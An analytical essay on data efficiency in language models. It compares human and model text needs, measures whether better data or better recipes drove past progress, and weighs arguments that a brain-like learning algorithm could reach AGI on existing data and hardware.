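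Qin and colleagues found that the benefit of rereading shrinks as models grow. They trained models of up to 600 million parameters and estimated how much new text the repeated text was worth. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted formula implies that rereading is worth at most four extra corpora of new text to a 600-million-parameter model, however many times the text is repeated. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the limit is about half a corpus. But that model is far larger than any they tested, and a theoretical study they cite, based on a much simpler kind of model, predicts that larger models benefit more from repetition. If Qin and colleagues are right, rereading helps least in very large networks, which were supposed to need less text.

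Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could perform with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a person. They first tried the usual approach of adding epochs and parameters, but both eventually made the model worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard setting that discourages memorising by shrinking the weights a little at every training step. For the largest models, the best value was about 30 times the usual one. With stronger weight decay, larger models were always better. Their loss fell towards an estimated floor of 3.43, the loss expected with unlimited parameters, and the gap above that floor shrank almost in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. The best model trained in the usual way had a loss of 3.75.

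They then trained several models on the same text, each from a different random starting point, and averaged their predictions, which lowered the loss further. They estimated that with unlimited models and unlimited parameters the loss would approach 3.17, which the usual method would need 5.17 times more text to reach. Nobody can train infinitely many models, so the more solid figure comes from the best group they trained. Its five models of 1.4 billion parameters each matched the loss the usual method would reach with 3.75 times more text. They also got most of a group's benefit from a single small model by training it on the group's output mixed with the original text.

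Kim and colleagues got a larger gain when they trained an existing model further on mathematics. A group of eight models, each trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, slightly outperformed a model trained in the standard way on all 73 billion. The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold improvement. Training an existing model further is closer to a person learning a new skill than pretraining from scratch is. But the comparison is with one standard recipe, and part of the gain came from changing that recipe's batch size.

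Later work has added to these gains. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models to predict the next token both from normal text and from text with random tokens hidden. When combined with strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times more text. They also tested the claim that diffusion models learn better when text is scarce. With ordinary weight decay, a diffusion model beat a next-token model, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the next-token model's was 3.42, so most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had come from using too little weight decay in the next-token model.

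The largest gain in data efficiency for models trained from scratch comes from Slowrun, a contest that gives entrants 100 million tokens and unlimited computing time. The baseline in *q0* (2026), a paper on making many passes over the same text, matched reference models trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold improvement before adding the paper's own methods. However, the reference models used a standard recipe, so part of the gain may reflect how poorly that recipe uses small amounts of text.

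In all of these experiments the text stayed fixed and the network remained a transformer, so the gains came from engineering, in the sense of a better way to learn. They show that ordinary pretraining wastes data, which is unsurprising because data have been plentiful. But they are far too small to explain the gap. Even multiplying Slowrun's tenfold gain by the 8.5-fold gain from unlimited parameters, which counts some of the same improvement twice, would only reduce the gap from 37,000-fold to about 435-fold.

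The resulting models also fall far short of human ability. Xu and colleagues' largest model, trained on 100 million tokens, answered 39% of ARC-Easy's elementary science questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, it scored 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. These models read web pages and had no senses, teachers or conversation, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the learning procedure. But abundant computing power did not make up for the shortage of text.

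### How much text is left

More text can't make a model more efficient at learning from text. If a developer trains a model on ten times as much text, the model gets better, but the ratio of its training text to what a person reads is ten times as large. More text could still bring the model's performance up to a person's, if there is enough of it.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast in *Will we run out of data?* that training sets would be about as large as the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers overtrain their models. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites an estimate that the stock is about 400 trillion tokens and would run out in 2028, or in 2026 with overtraining.

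Disclosed training sets have not reached that point. Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens would be a tenth of the stock, and more than twice the size of FineWeb, an open collection of cleaned web text that *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) puts at 18.5 trillion tokens. The top of Patel's range for frontier models would be most or all of the stock. But such totals can overstate how much human text a model has used, since they may include generated text and repeated passes over the same text.

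Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by only 3%. If developers keep to a fixed number of tokens per parameter, fourfold computation requires twice as much text, so they would use up a tenfold reserve in a little over three years. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, training on ten times as much text would reduce the data term by a factor of 2.3.

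Whether that would be enough depends on how much text human-level performance requires. The sceptic in *Will scaling work?* estimated that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 operations and 100,000 times more data than seemed to be available. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^35 operations corresponds to about 580 quadrillion tokens, which is still about 1,400 times the larger estimate of the stock.

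Patel gave the sceptic a 30% chance of being right. The sceptic's arithmetic still holds, but the forecast now looks wrong. The models that OpenAI says have answered open questions in mathematics can't have been trained on 580 quadrillion tokens of human text, because nothing close to that amount exists. The formula counts only parameters and pretraining tokens, so it leaves out whatever those models gained from reinforcement learning and expert demonstrations.

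## Whether data or model design produced past progress

A recent model can be far better than one trained a few years earlier with the same amount of computation. Forecasters usually call this improvement "algorithmic progress". In August 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that the name is misleading because most of the improvement comes from better training data. The scaling law doesn't account for differences in data quality, since it treats all tokens as equal.

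Millidge's main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. He says the two have practically identical architectures and training setups, yet Qwen3 is so much better that training a model to match it on Llama 2's kind of data would take orders of magnitude more computation. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3's training data included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, aimed at the skills that developers test. Millidge thinks Llama 2 would probably still be better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, an ability nobody measures.

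Qwen3's training set was also larger, so this comparison can't separate better data from more data. Millidge admitted that he was relying mainly on experience. To test his view, he proposed taking a model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings) from 2022 and one from 2025, and training each on each year's data with the same amount of computation. He expected the data to matter much more than the recipe. He did count RLVR as a real algorithmic advance, though one that depends heavily on its training tasks.

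### Seven recipes crossed with seven data sets

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published a version of this experiment in September 2026. They chose a public recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was OLMo 2's. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web, which its makers filtered with a program trained to predict which text improves a model.

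Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations at one computing budget and measured how scores rose across five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They couldn't compare them by loss because a model is best at predicting text like its own training set.

They summarised each improvement as a compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed for a given score. Suppose the GPT-2 recipe scores 40 after 10^19 operations, and the newer recipe's curve, on the same data, first reaches 40 at 2.7 × 10^18 operations. The multiplier is then 10^19 divided by 2.7 × 10^18, or about 3.7. They calculated the multiplier for data in the same way, comparing two data sets with the recipe held fixed.

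| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

Better data reduced the required computation by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han divide the first factor by the second and conclude that data contributed 3.24 times as much as recipes. This overstates the difference, because savings of this kind multiply. The reduction from data equals about 3.6 successive halvings and the reduction from recipes about 1.9, so data contributed roughly twice as much.

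They also describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent. To test this, they predicted each of the 49 scores by taking the average and adding one number for the recipe and another for the data. These predictions explained 88% of the variance in the scores, leaving 12% for noise and for recipes that suit particular data. But if the savings were fully independent, changing both would have given a multiplier of 44, rather than the 15 in the table, which comes from compounding their joint yearly rate over six years. One possible reason is that the curves have different slopes, so adding the same number of points saves different amounts of computation. Whatever the reason, a developer who adopts both improvements shouldn't expect the full benefit of each.

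### What a small experiment can't measure

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Training Chinchilla took about 59,000 times as much computation. Even OpenWebText can supply 6 billion tokens without repetition, so the experiment mainly measured the quality of the text and captured little of the benefit of having more of it.

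It also measured quality by ten particular tests. The Pile, a later collection from 22 sources that include patents, legal opinions and code, did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that little of this material helps with general questions in English, and they expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because it has more text. Even at this scale, a coding test might have ranked the collections differently.

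They also think filtering may matter less for large models. Bad text takes up capacity that a small model needs, whereas a large model can learn the useful parts anyway. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text repeatedly. However, some evidence points to substantial gains from better data in larger runs. Li and colleagues (2024) compared text collections in training runs of 10^20 to 10^22 operations and claimed a tenfold compute saving for their best one, although most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another.

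The experiment probably also understates the value of better recipes. Training a very large model can fail because the weight adjustments become unstable, the chips run out of memory or communication between them becomes too slow. Much of model research goes into preventing these failures. A recipe that makes a run with 10^25 operations possible is extremely valuable to a developer, but a run with 10^19 operations doesn't measure that benefit.

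Some of Patel and Han's omissions understate the contribution of data. They left out synthetic text and expert demonstrations, which are central to Millidge's argument. They also studied only pretraining, although they say many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning. Their result is good evidence that better web text helped more than better recipes in small pretraining runs, but it can't show how much each contributed at a leading laboratory.

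### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Over a longer period, model design appears to account for much more of the progress. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI and his colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given loss had fallen by a factor of about three a year. The total reduction between 2012 and 2023 was a factor of about 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the innovations responsible.

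They started by removing modern components from a small transformer one at a time. Most had saved less than a factor of two. They also measured all the changes together, including the move to transformers from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design that reads text in order and carries forward a running summary. The combined saving was only 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for innovations they hadn't tested, the total stayed below 100-fold.

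Gundlach and colleagues then looked for savings that grow with the size of the training run. They trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the loss above the unavoidable minimum. With C operations, this excess loss fell in proportion to 1/C^0.093 for transformers and 1/C^0.067 for LSTMs. An LSTM therefore needs computation proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with C operations. The transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in computation.

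Most of the other changes didn't behave like this. A transformer with several of its later components reverted to older versions had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. The main exception was the Chinchilla correction, which replaced the earlier advice to use most of any extra computation for a larger model rather than more text. By the formula Gundlach and colleagues derive, the correction saves almost no computation at 10^19 operations, but reduces the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, their figure for 2023.

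Extending the curves to that budget gives a 352-fold saving from the move to transformers. Multiplying this by 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 for everything else gives a total of about 3,360. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of this total, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply.

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000. In the paper's first version, the total was 6,930 and the gap only about threefold, so a reader suggested that data could have contributed at most a factor of three in 11 years. A coauthor replied online that the paper doesn't attribute the remainder to data. Other possible explanations include better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small innovations, and errors in the extrapolation.

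Loss is also a poor measure of the value of better data. A model trained on textbooks may answer more questions correctly without getting any better at predicting ordinary web pages. The estimate of 22,000, and any remainder calculated from it, might therefore leave out most of the improvement Millidge has in mind.

Another weakness is that the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, as Ho points out. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25%, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The move to transformers and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain, so this conclusion is much more reliable than any of the totals.

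Patel and Han's result is compatible with this one. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the period they studied starts after the largest change in design. They also chose the best model size for every combination, so the 2019 recipe benefited from a 2022 discovery. Data could have contributed more than model design from 2019 to 2025 even if one change of architecture accounts for most of the progress over a longer period.

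Gains that grow with scale also make yearly rates of "algorithmic progress" hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains larger and larger transformers without changing their design. Compared with LSTMs, the developer's efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year, but compared with an ordinary transformer it doesn't improve at all. The apparent progress comes from one old invention, the transformer, whose advantage over LSTMs grows as the developer uses more compute.

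### Other attempts to divide the credit

Ho now doubts that new algorithms explain most of the progress he measured. His best guess, counting reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, is that the compute needed for a given level of performance now falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. At that rate, it would have fallen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and he finds the two models' designs too similar to explain a drop that large.

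Ho thinks better data and gains that grow with scale together explain the progress. His case for data rests partly on distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train the teacher. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training computation, which gains from scale can't easily explain. Even so, he isn't sure that his explanation fits the numbers.

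Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorts the gains into categories. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten in total. He treats longer prompts, better use of particular chips and better data as separate categories. He puts RLVR in another category, for changes that gave models new abilities and are hard to express as compute savings.

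Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for the learning algorithm, 2.5 for better use of the hardware and 8 for better data. He chose these numbers so that their product would be 600, and he says that he has never trained a language model. Still, they are fairly close to the 12.0 and 3.7 that Patel and Han measured seven months later.

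A reader of Byrnes's post objected that synthetic data should count as algorithmic progress. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go from games against itself, and those games were good training data only because the learning method was good. The same objection applies to filtered web text. In the experiment, swapping OpenWebText for UltraFineWeb changes only the data, but building UltraFineWeb required a new filtering method. Someone who credits the filter to engineering can accept all of Patel and Han's measurements and still reject their main conclusion.

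Comparing finished models doesn't settle such disputes. Another reader pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth of the computation that two model families from 2023 needed to get the same score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. The reader thought DeepMind had better methods, but Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data had about 20 times more book text. Both explanations fit the result, and choosing between them would require training a model with one laboratory's methods on the other's data.

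### What the catch-up of open models shows

Open models, whose weights are published, have stayed close behind the best closed ones. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel cites a lag of four months as evidence that data drives progress. Competitors can collect a closed model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but they can't get its training settings or architectural refinements this way. Patel argues that catching up would be harder if those settings and refinements mattered most.

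Open models may be more than four months behind. *How far behind are open models* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Public tests favour developers who train on similar questions. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also doubts that a popular index showing open models closer than ever reflects the true frontier.

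Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) find in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models now catch up faster. An open model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024, but Kimi K2.6 took only 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. They chose the benchmarks themselves, and they still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, although an open model may score higher.

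Patel is right that copying answers helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a company with a tenth of the frontier's computing power could compete, and finds copying answers more promising than inventing better methods or reproducing a rival's. It estimates, on patchy evidence, that a company that copies answers needs several times less computation. Copying also takes surprisingly little text. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 model, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

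But developers can copy designs too. Closed laboratories keep many details secret, yet several competitors built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program, within seven months of its release despite limited public information. Epoch AI adds that researchers change employers and talk to one another. According to Cloutier and colleagues, open developers usually catch up by reverse-engineering, and distillation makes this faster.

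Growing computing budgets can also keep the lag short. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training computation for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to using about 12 times as much computation each year. A company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power and equally good methods would then be about 11 months behind, or about seven months if efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses. This calculation is rough, but the lag on private tests is eight to ten months, so copied answers needn't explain much of it.

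Patel's argument also has a gap even if copied answers explain all the catching up. Suppose a laboratory invents a better architecture and its model starts solving harder problems. A competitor could then give an ordinary transformer some of the same skill by training it on the solutions. The competitor would have caught up through data even though the original advance came from design. The speed of catching up is therefore evidence of how easily skills spread once a model has them, but it provides very little evidence of how the first model got them.

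### Why past gains don't identify the missing ability

The same experiments can be used to estimate how much less text models now need. Under Chinchilla's rule, model size and the amount of text grow at the same rate, so the text needed is proportional to the square root of the computation. The 15-fold saving in computation from changing both recipe and data therefore corresponds to about four times less text, and better recipes alone would save a factor of about two. Six years of progress on both did little to close the 37,000-fold gap between DeepSeek-V3 and an avid reader.

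If AGI is defined only by performance, this may not matter, and the open question is how long developers can keep improving the data. Patel and Han note that most of their collections were selected from the same scrape of the web, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of text by filtering it. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, suggested to them that automated researchers could speed up the filtering, because testing a filter only requires training models on the filtered text and comparing their scores.

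Millidge's belief that data produced most of the progress made him expect AGI later. He argues that if developers must pay experts to demonstrate every skill, today's systems still lack the core ability to learn that an AGI would need. Someone else could accept the same history and expect developers to continue this way until AI systems can do nearly every job.

The record since 2019 also cannot show what a new architecture would achieve, because Patel and Han tested only transformers. The last major change of architecture, from LSTMs to transformers, produced a far larger gain than any other change that Gundlach and colleagues examined. That gain would have been easy to miss in a small experiment. If Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves hold for smaller runs, LSTMs and transformers would have performed equally well at about 10^13 operations, a millionth of Patel and Han's largest compute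 budget.

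## The argument that existing data and compute are enough

Some researchers expect the next big gain to come from another invention on the scale of the transformer. They think laboratories already have enough data and computing power for AGI and lack only the right learning algorithm. Their evidence is the human brain, which manages without trillions of tokens or a data centre. The argument runs as follows:

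1. People become generally intelligent on the data of one childhood.
2. The computation that a brain performs in that time is within reach of present hardware.
3. Nothing in the way a brain learns is beyond a computer.
4. So some learning algorithm could turn a childhood's data into general intelligence on present hardware, and that algorithm is what developers lack.

Few people dispute that humans learn to think from the data of one childhood, although they disagree about how to count that data. But the data a child receives depends on what the child does, whereas laboratories have mostly text. The human example therefore supports the claim that a small amount of data is enough, but not the stronger claim that the text developers already have is enough.

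People who make this argument usually assume that a computer could learn as a brain does. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. A simulation based on a correct and complete theory of these units could do whatever the cortex does, including language and science. Dozens of theories exist, but they contradict one another, and the simulations built on them are toy models.

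### How much computation a brain performs

The premise about hardware is the one we can check with numbers. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several estimation methods. In the method he trusts most, he counts the signals that cross synapses each second and multiplies by the number of operations needed to reproduce each signal's effect. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. He also scaled up from computer models of the retina and visual cortex, and used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. He thinks 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%.

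Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 operations a second performs about 6 × 10^23 operations by the age of 20. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Total over 20 years | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, bottom of range | 10^13 | 6 × 10^21 | 79,000 times less |
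| Carlsmith, central estimate | 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 | 790 times less |
| Carlsmith, top of range | 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | 8 times less |
| Carlsmith, unlikely to need more | 10^21 | 6 × 10^29 | 1,300 times more |

The brain would have to perform about 8 × 10^17 operations a second for 20 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is also uncertain, because it is based on public statements by xAI that were often vague. If that figure is ten times too high, the central estimate for the brain's 20-year total is still about 80 times smaller than Grok 4's, but the top of the range is slightly larger.

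So the hardware premise holds across the range that Carlsmith finds plausible, but the calculation leaves out several things, including memory and the computation needed for learning. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation whose author couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights it needed and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step. Carlsmith also points out that training an AI system normally takes far more computation than running it, and gives the example of an image classifier that took a billion times more computation to train than to classify one picture. Multiplying the brain's speed by 20 years assumes that the machine, like a person, learns during ordinary operation.

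That assumption makes a large difference. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) calculates that raising an engineer to age 20 takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. He cites an estimate, apparently extrapolated from language models, that the equivalent ratio for AI could be several hundred million. He has no good explanation for the difference.

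The estimates also assume that the programmer knows which details of the brain matter. A programmer who didn't know might have to simulate a lot of irrelevant biology. Byrnes gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Perfect imitations of it struggled to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster, although looser imitations had run well on the PCs of the 1990s. Byrnes uses the example to argue that AGI could need less computation than a simulated brain. It also shows how much more computation someone could need if they copied the brain without understanding it.

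### One graphics card

Byrnes thinks that even Carlsmith's central estimate is too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he allows for at most 10^14 synaptic signals per second, with one operation for each. He thinks a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could perhaps reduce this by another factor of 100, though he says he offers no justification for that number. An RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, performs 8.3 × 10^13 operations per second. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with this card could run an AGI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, after researchers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

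Memory is the weakest part of this estimate. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, which would fit in the 16 gigabytes he assumed for the card. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, which would not fit on the card, but kept his headline probability. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI, told him that training would need about a thousand such cards to have enough memory.

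In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes extends the claim from running an AGI to training one from scratch. He expects training to take a thousand times less computation than GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 operations, which would take one RTX 4090 seven and a half years. Byrnes guesses "many months" for a single card, which would require even less computation. He says that in practice researchers would probably use about ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

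Byrnes calls the missing algorithm a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He argues that the brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and that evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which it had evolved for. He expects someone to find the algorithm in 5 to 25 years, though he stresses that nobody knows. He thinks that once a system based on it does anything impressive, at most 30 person-years of further research would take it far beyond human ability.

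### The opposite lesson

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, also thinks that current AI doesn't learn the way people do, and concludes that AGI is far away. In 2025, Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. It first imitated 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play, and then played against itself for 60,000 years, by Bouchard's figure. That is over 2,500 times the 23 years of practice a person would have after playing 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. A later estimate, based on the program's published training speed, puts the self-play at 13,300 years, which would cut the ratio to about 580. Professional players also learned AlphaStar's habits and, according to some top players, may have worked out how to beat it, whereas AlphaStar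 had stopped learning. Bouchard argues that most jobs change in the same way, so a system that needs thousands of times more experience than a person will always be out of date.

Bouchard thinks fixing this requires progress on several open research problems, including learning from video, planning at several levels of detail and continual learning, and that more computing power won't fix it. Nobody can predict when basic research will succeed, so Bouchard declines to say whether AGI is 30 years away or 120.

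Bouchard and Byrnes both think that a learning algorithm is missing and that scaling up language models won't supply it, and Byrnes has said that their views sound compatible. Their forecasts differ, but the argument from the human case can't favour either one because it doesn't imply a timeline. Byrnes bases his forecast on the further belief that the algorithm is simple, while Bouchard's is based on how little progress has been made on the open problems.

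Of the two, Bouchard's is harder to defend. If the timing of basic research is as unpredictable as Bouchard says, a probability below 1 in 1,000 over seven years is far too confident. Bouchard also cited as evidence that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any scientific field. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that its models have since answered open mathematical questions.

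### Finding the algorithm

An algorithm can be short and still be very hard to find. Evolution found the brain's way of learning by testing variants over hundreds of millions of years, with each animal's life as one test. If researchers had to search the same way, the compute needed for testing would matter more than the compute needed for the final training run. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a compute budget the size of Grok 4's would cover about 800 tests of 20 years each, far fewer than evolution ran.

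Byrnes doesn't think researchers have to repeat evolution's search. He accepts that evolution tuned some of the brain's structure and settings, but expects that a small team could work these out by trial and error. Unlike evolution, researchers can understand why a design failed, abandon it after an hour and borrow ideas from neuroscience. But short tests can miss an improvement that only shows up at scale, as a small enough comparison of transformers with LSTMs would have done.

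The short time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees suggests that the step from an ape's brain to ours was small. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If apes, or even rats, already had most of the algorithm, nearly all of the evolutionary work may have gone into the part we share with them, and no AI project has reproduced that part yet.

Another objection is that if such a powerful algorithm were available, someone would have found it by now because it would make so much money. Byrnes concedes that technologies with such obvious value rarely appear in one jump long after they became possible. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. He also points out that mathematicians haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers with a million-dollar prize, but that doesn't mean the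 proof must be long. He's right that an idea can be simple in hindsight and still take decades to find, but by the same reasoning, this one may take many more decades.

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that researchers are unlikely to discover the complete algorithm all at once. He says the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide but still took many years of research to develop. He expects a weaker version of any new method to appear first, on a very large cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a powerful system on a gaming card. That early version might need a thousand times more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime.

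At Carlsmith's central estimate, training a first version of the algorithm that was a thousand times less efficient than the brain's would take about 6 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than Grok 4 took. Existing hardware could therefore be enough even for such an inefficient version. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the same version would need over a hundred times more computation than Grok 4, and developers would have to improve it a great deal before they could train it.

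Another commenter supports Greenblatt by arguing that natural selection keeps only changes that help immediately, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. Researchers who find some of the parts should therefore see some of the benefit. Someone replied that engineers also developed the steam engine in small steps, but a copy of a finished engine, built piece by piece, may not work until the last piece is in place.

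### Practising in an imagined world

Researchers have found some candidates for parts of the algorithm. The best developed is model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict how its surroundings will respond and then uses the predictions to plan or practise. With a good model, the program can simulate a thousand moves for each one it makes, whereas a language model trained with RLVR learns only from attempts it carries out.

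EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, does this in three steps:

1. It turns each screen of a game into a compact summary and learns to predict the next summary, and the reward, from the action taken.
2. Before each move, it samples a limited number of possible actions, predicts where they lead and spends most of its search on the promising ones.
3. It returns to earlier experience and works out again, with its improved predictions, what it should have done, which gives it new lessons from old games.

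Wang and colleagues tested EfficientZero V2 on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games in which a program gets about two hours of play per game. Researchers convert each score with the formula (program − random) / (person − random), so random play scores 0 and the human benchmark scores 1. EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29.

These averages combine very uneven results. The program beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. In *Asterix* it scored about 62,000 points against the human score of 8,500, but in *Private Eye* it scored 100 against roughly 70,000. It did best in games that reward quick reactions with frequent points. It did badly where points are rare and a player has to explore a large map or work towards a distant goal, perhaps because, unlike people, it doesn't already know what doors, keys and clues are for.

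Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), applies the idea to *Minecraft*, a game in which players dig for materials and build tools from them. The agent's goal is to obtain a diamond, which takes thousands of actions. The researchers first trained a large transformer on 2,500 hours of recorded human play to generate the video that would follow any mouse movement or key press. The agent then practised entirely inside this generated video, with rewards based on labelled events in the recordings.

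Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training. It did much better than earlier agents that imitated human players, even though they had used 100 times more data. When only 100 of the 2,500 hours of recordings included the player's mouse and keyboard actions, the model still learned most of what it could about the effects of actions. This matters because video without recorded actions is much more plentiful than video with them.

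A hundredfold saving is much larger than the gains that better pretraining has produced from a fixed amount of text. But 2,500 hours is about five months of waking life, and a child can learn to find diamonds in less time. Both programs also worked in games, where the rules are fixed and the same situations recur. Nobody has yet built a world model broad enough for an AI to practise running a department, for example. Waymo and Tesla already train their driving software in learned simulators, but they still rely on far more driving than any person gets.

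### Paying for data with computation

These methods need less data because they do more computation on each piece of it. EfficientZero V2 searches before every move and keeps reprocessing old games, while Dreamer 4 has to generate the video it practises on. The experiments that trained groups of models on a fixed amount of text also used more computation for each piece of data. The LessWrong post that tries to explain away the data gap concludes that most ways of closing it would increase the total computation used in training, so training an AGI would probably take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer graphics card can supply.

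If that is right, Byrnes's gaming card is not enough, but the argument may still hold. A thousand such cards perform about 8 × 10^16 operations a second, and running them for 20 years would take a tenth of the computation used to train Grok 4. The estimate is only a minimum, so the true requirement could be much larger. Even if the existing hardware isn't enough, the existing data might be.

Byrnes can answer that the brain seems to need less of both data and computation. It learns from very little data and, on Carlsmith's central estimate, uses hundreds of times less computation than a large training run. Anyone who thinks that learning from less data always requires more computation must therefore argue that the brain performs far more than 10^15 useful operations a second, or that the comparison with machines fails for some other reason. But Byrnes has no working algorithm to show that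 a computer can reduce both at once. More accurate measurements of the brain would help settle this, as would a program that learned a wide range of skills from little data without a large increase in computation.

### Seven million parameters

One line of work has tried to reduce both the data and the parameters a model needs. ARC-AGI puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a network with only 7 million parameters to solve these puzzles. Her Tiny Recursive Model applies its two layers repeatedly. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, updates the notes several times, uses them to correct the draft, and repeats the cycle. It solved 45% of the puzzles in the first version of the test and 8% in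 the harder second version, more than most language models of the time, which had more than ten thousand times as many parameters.

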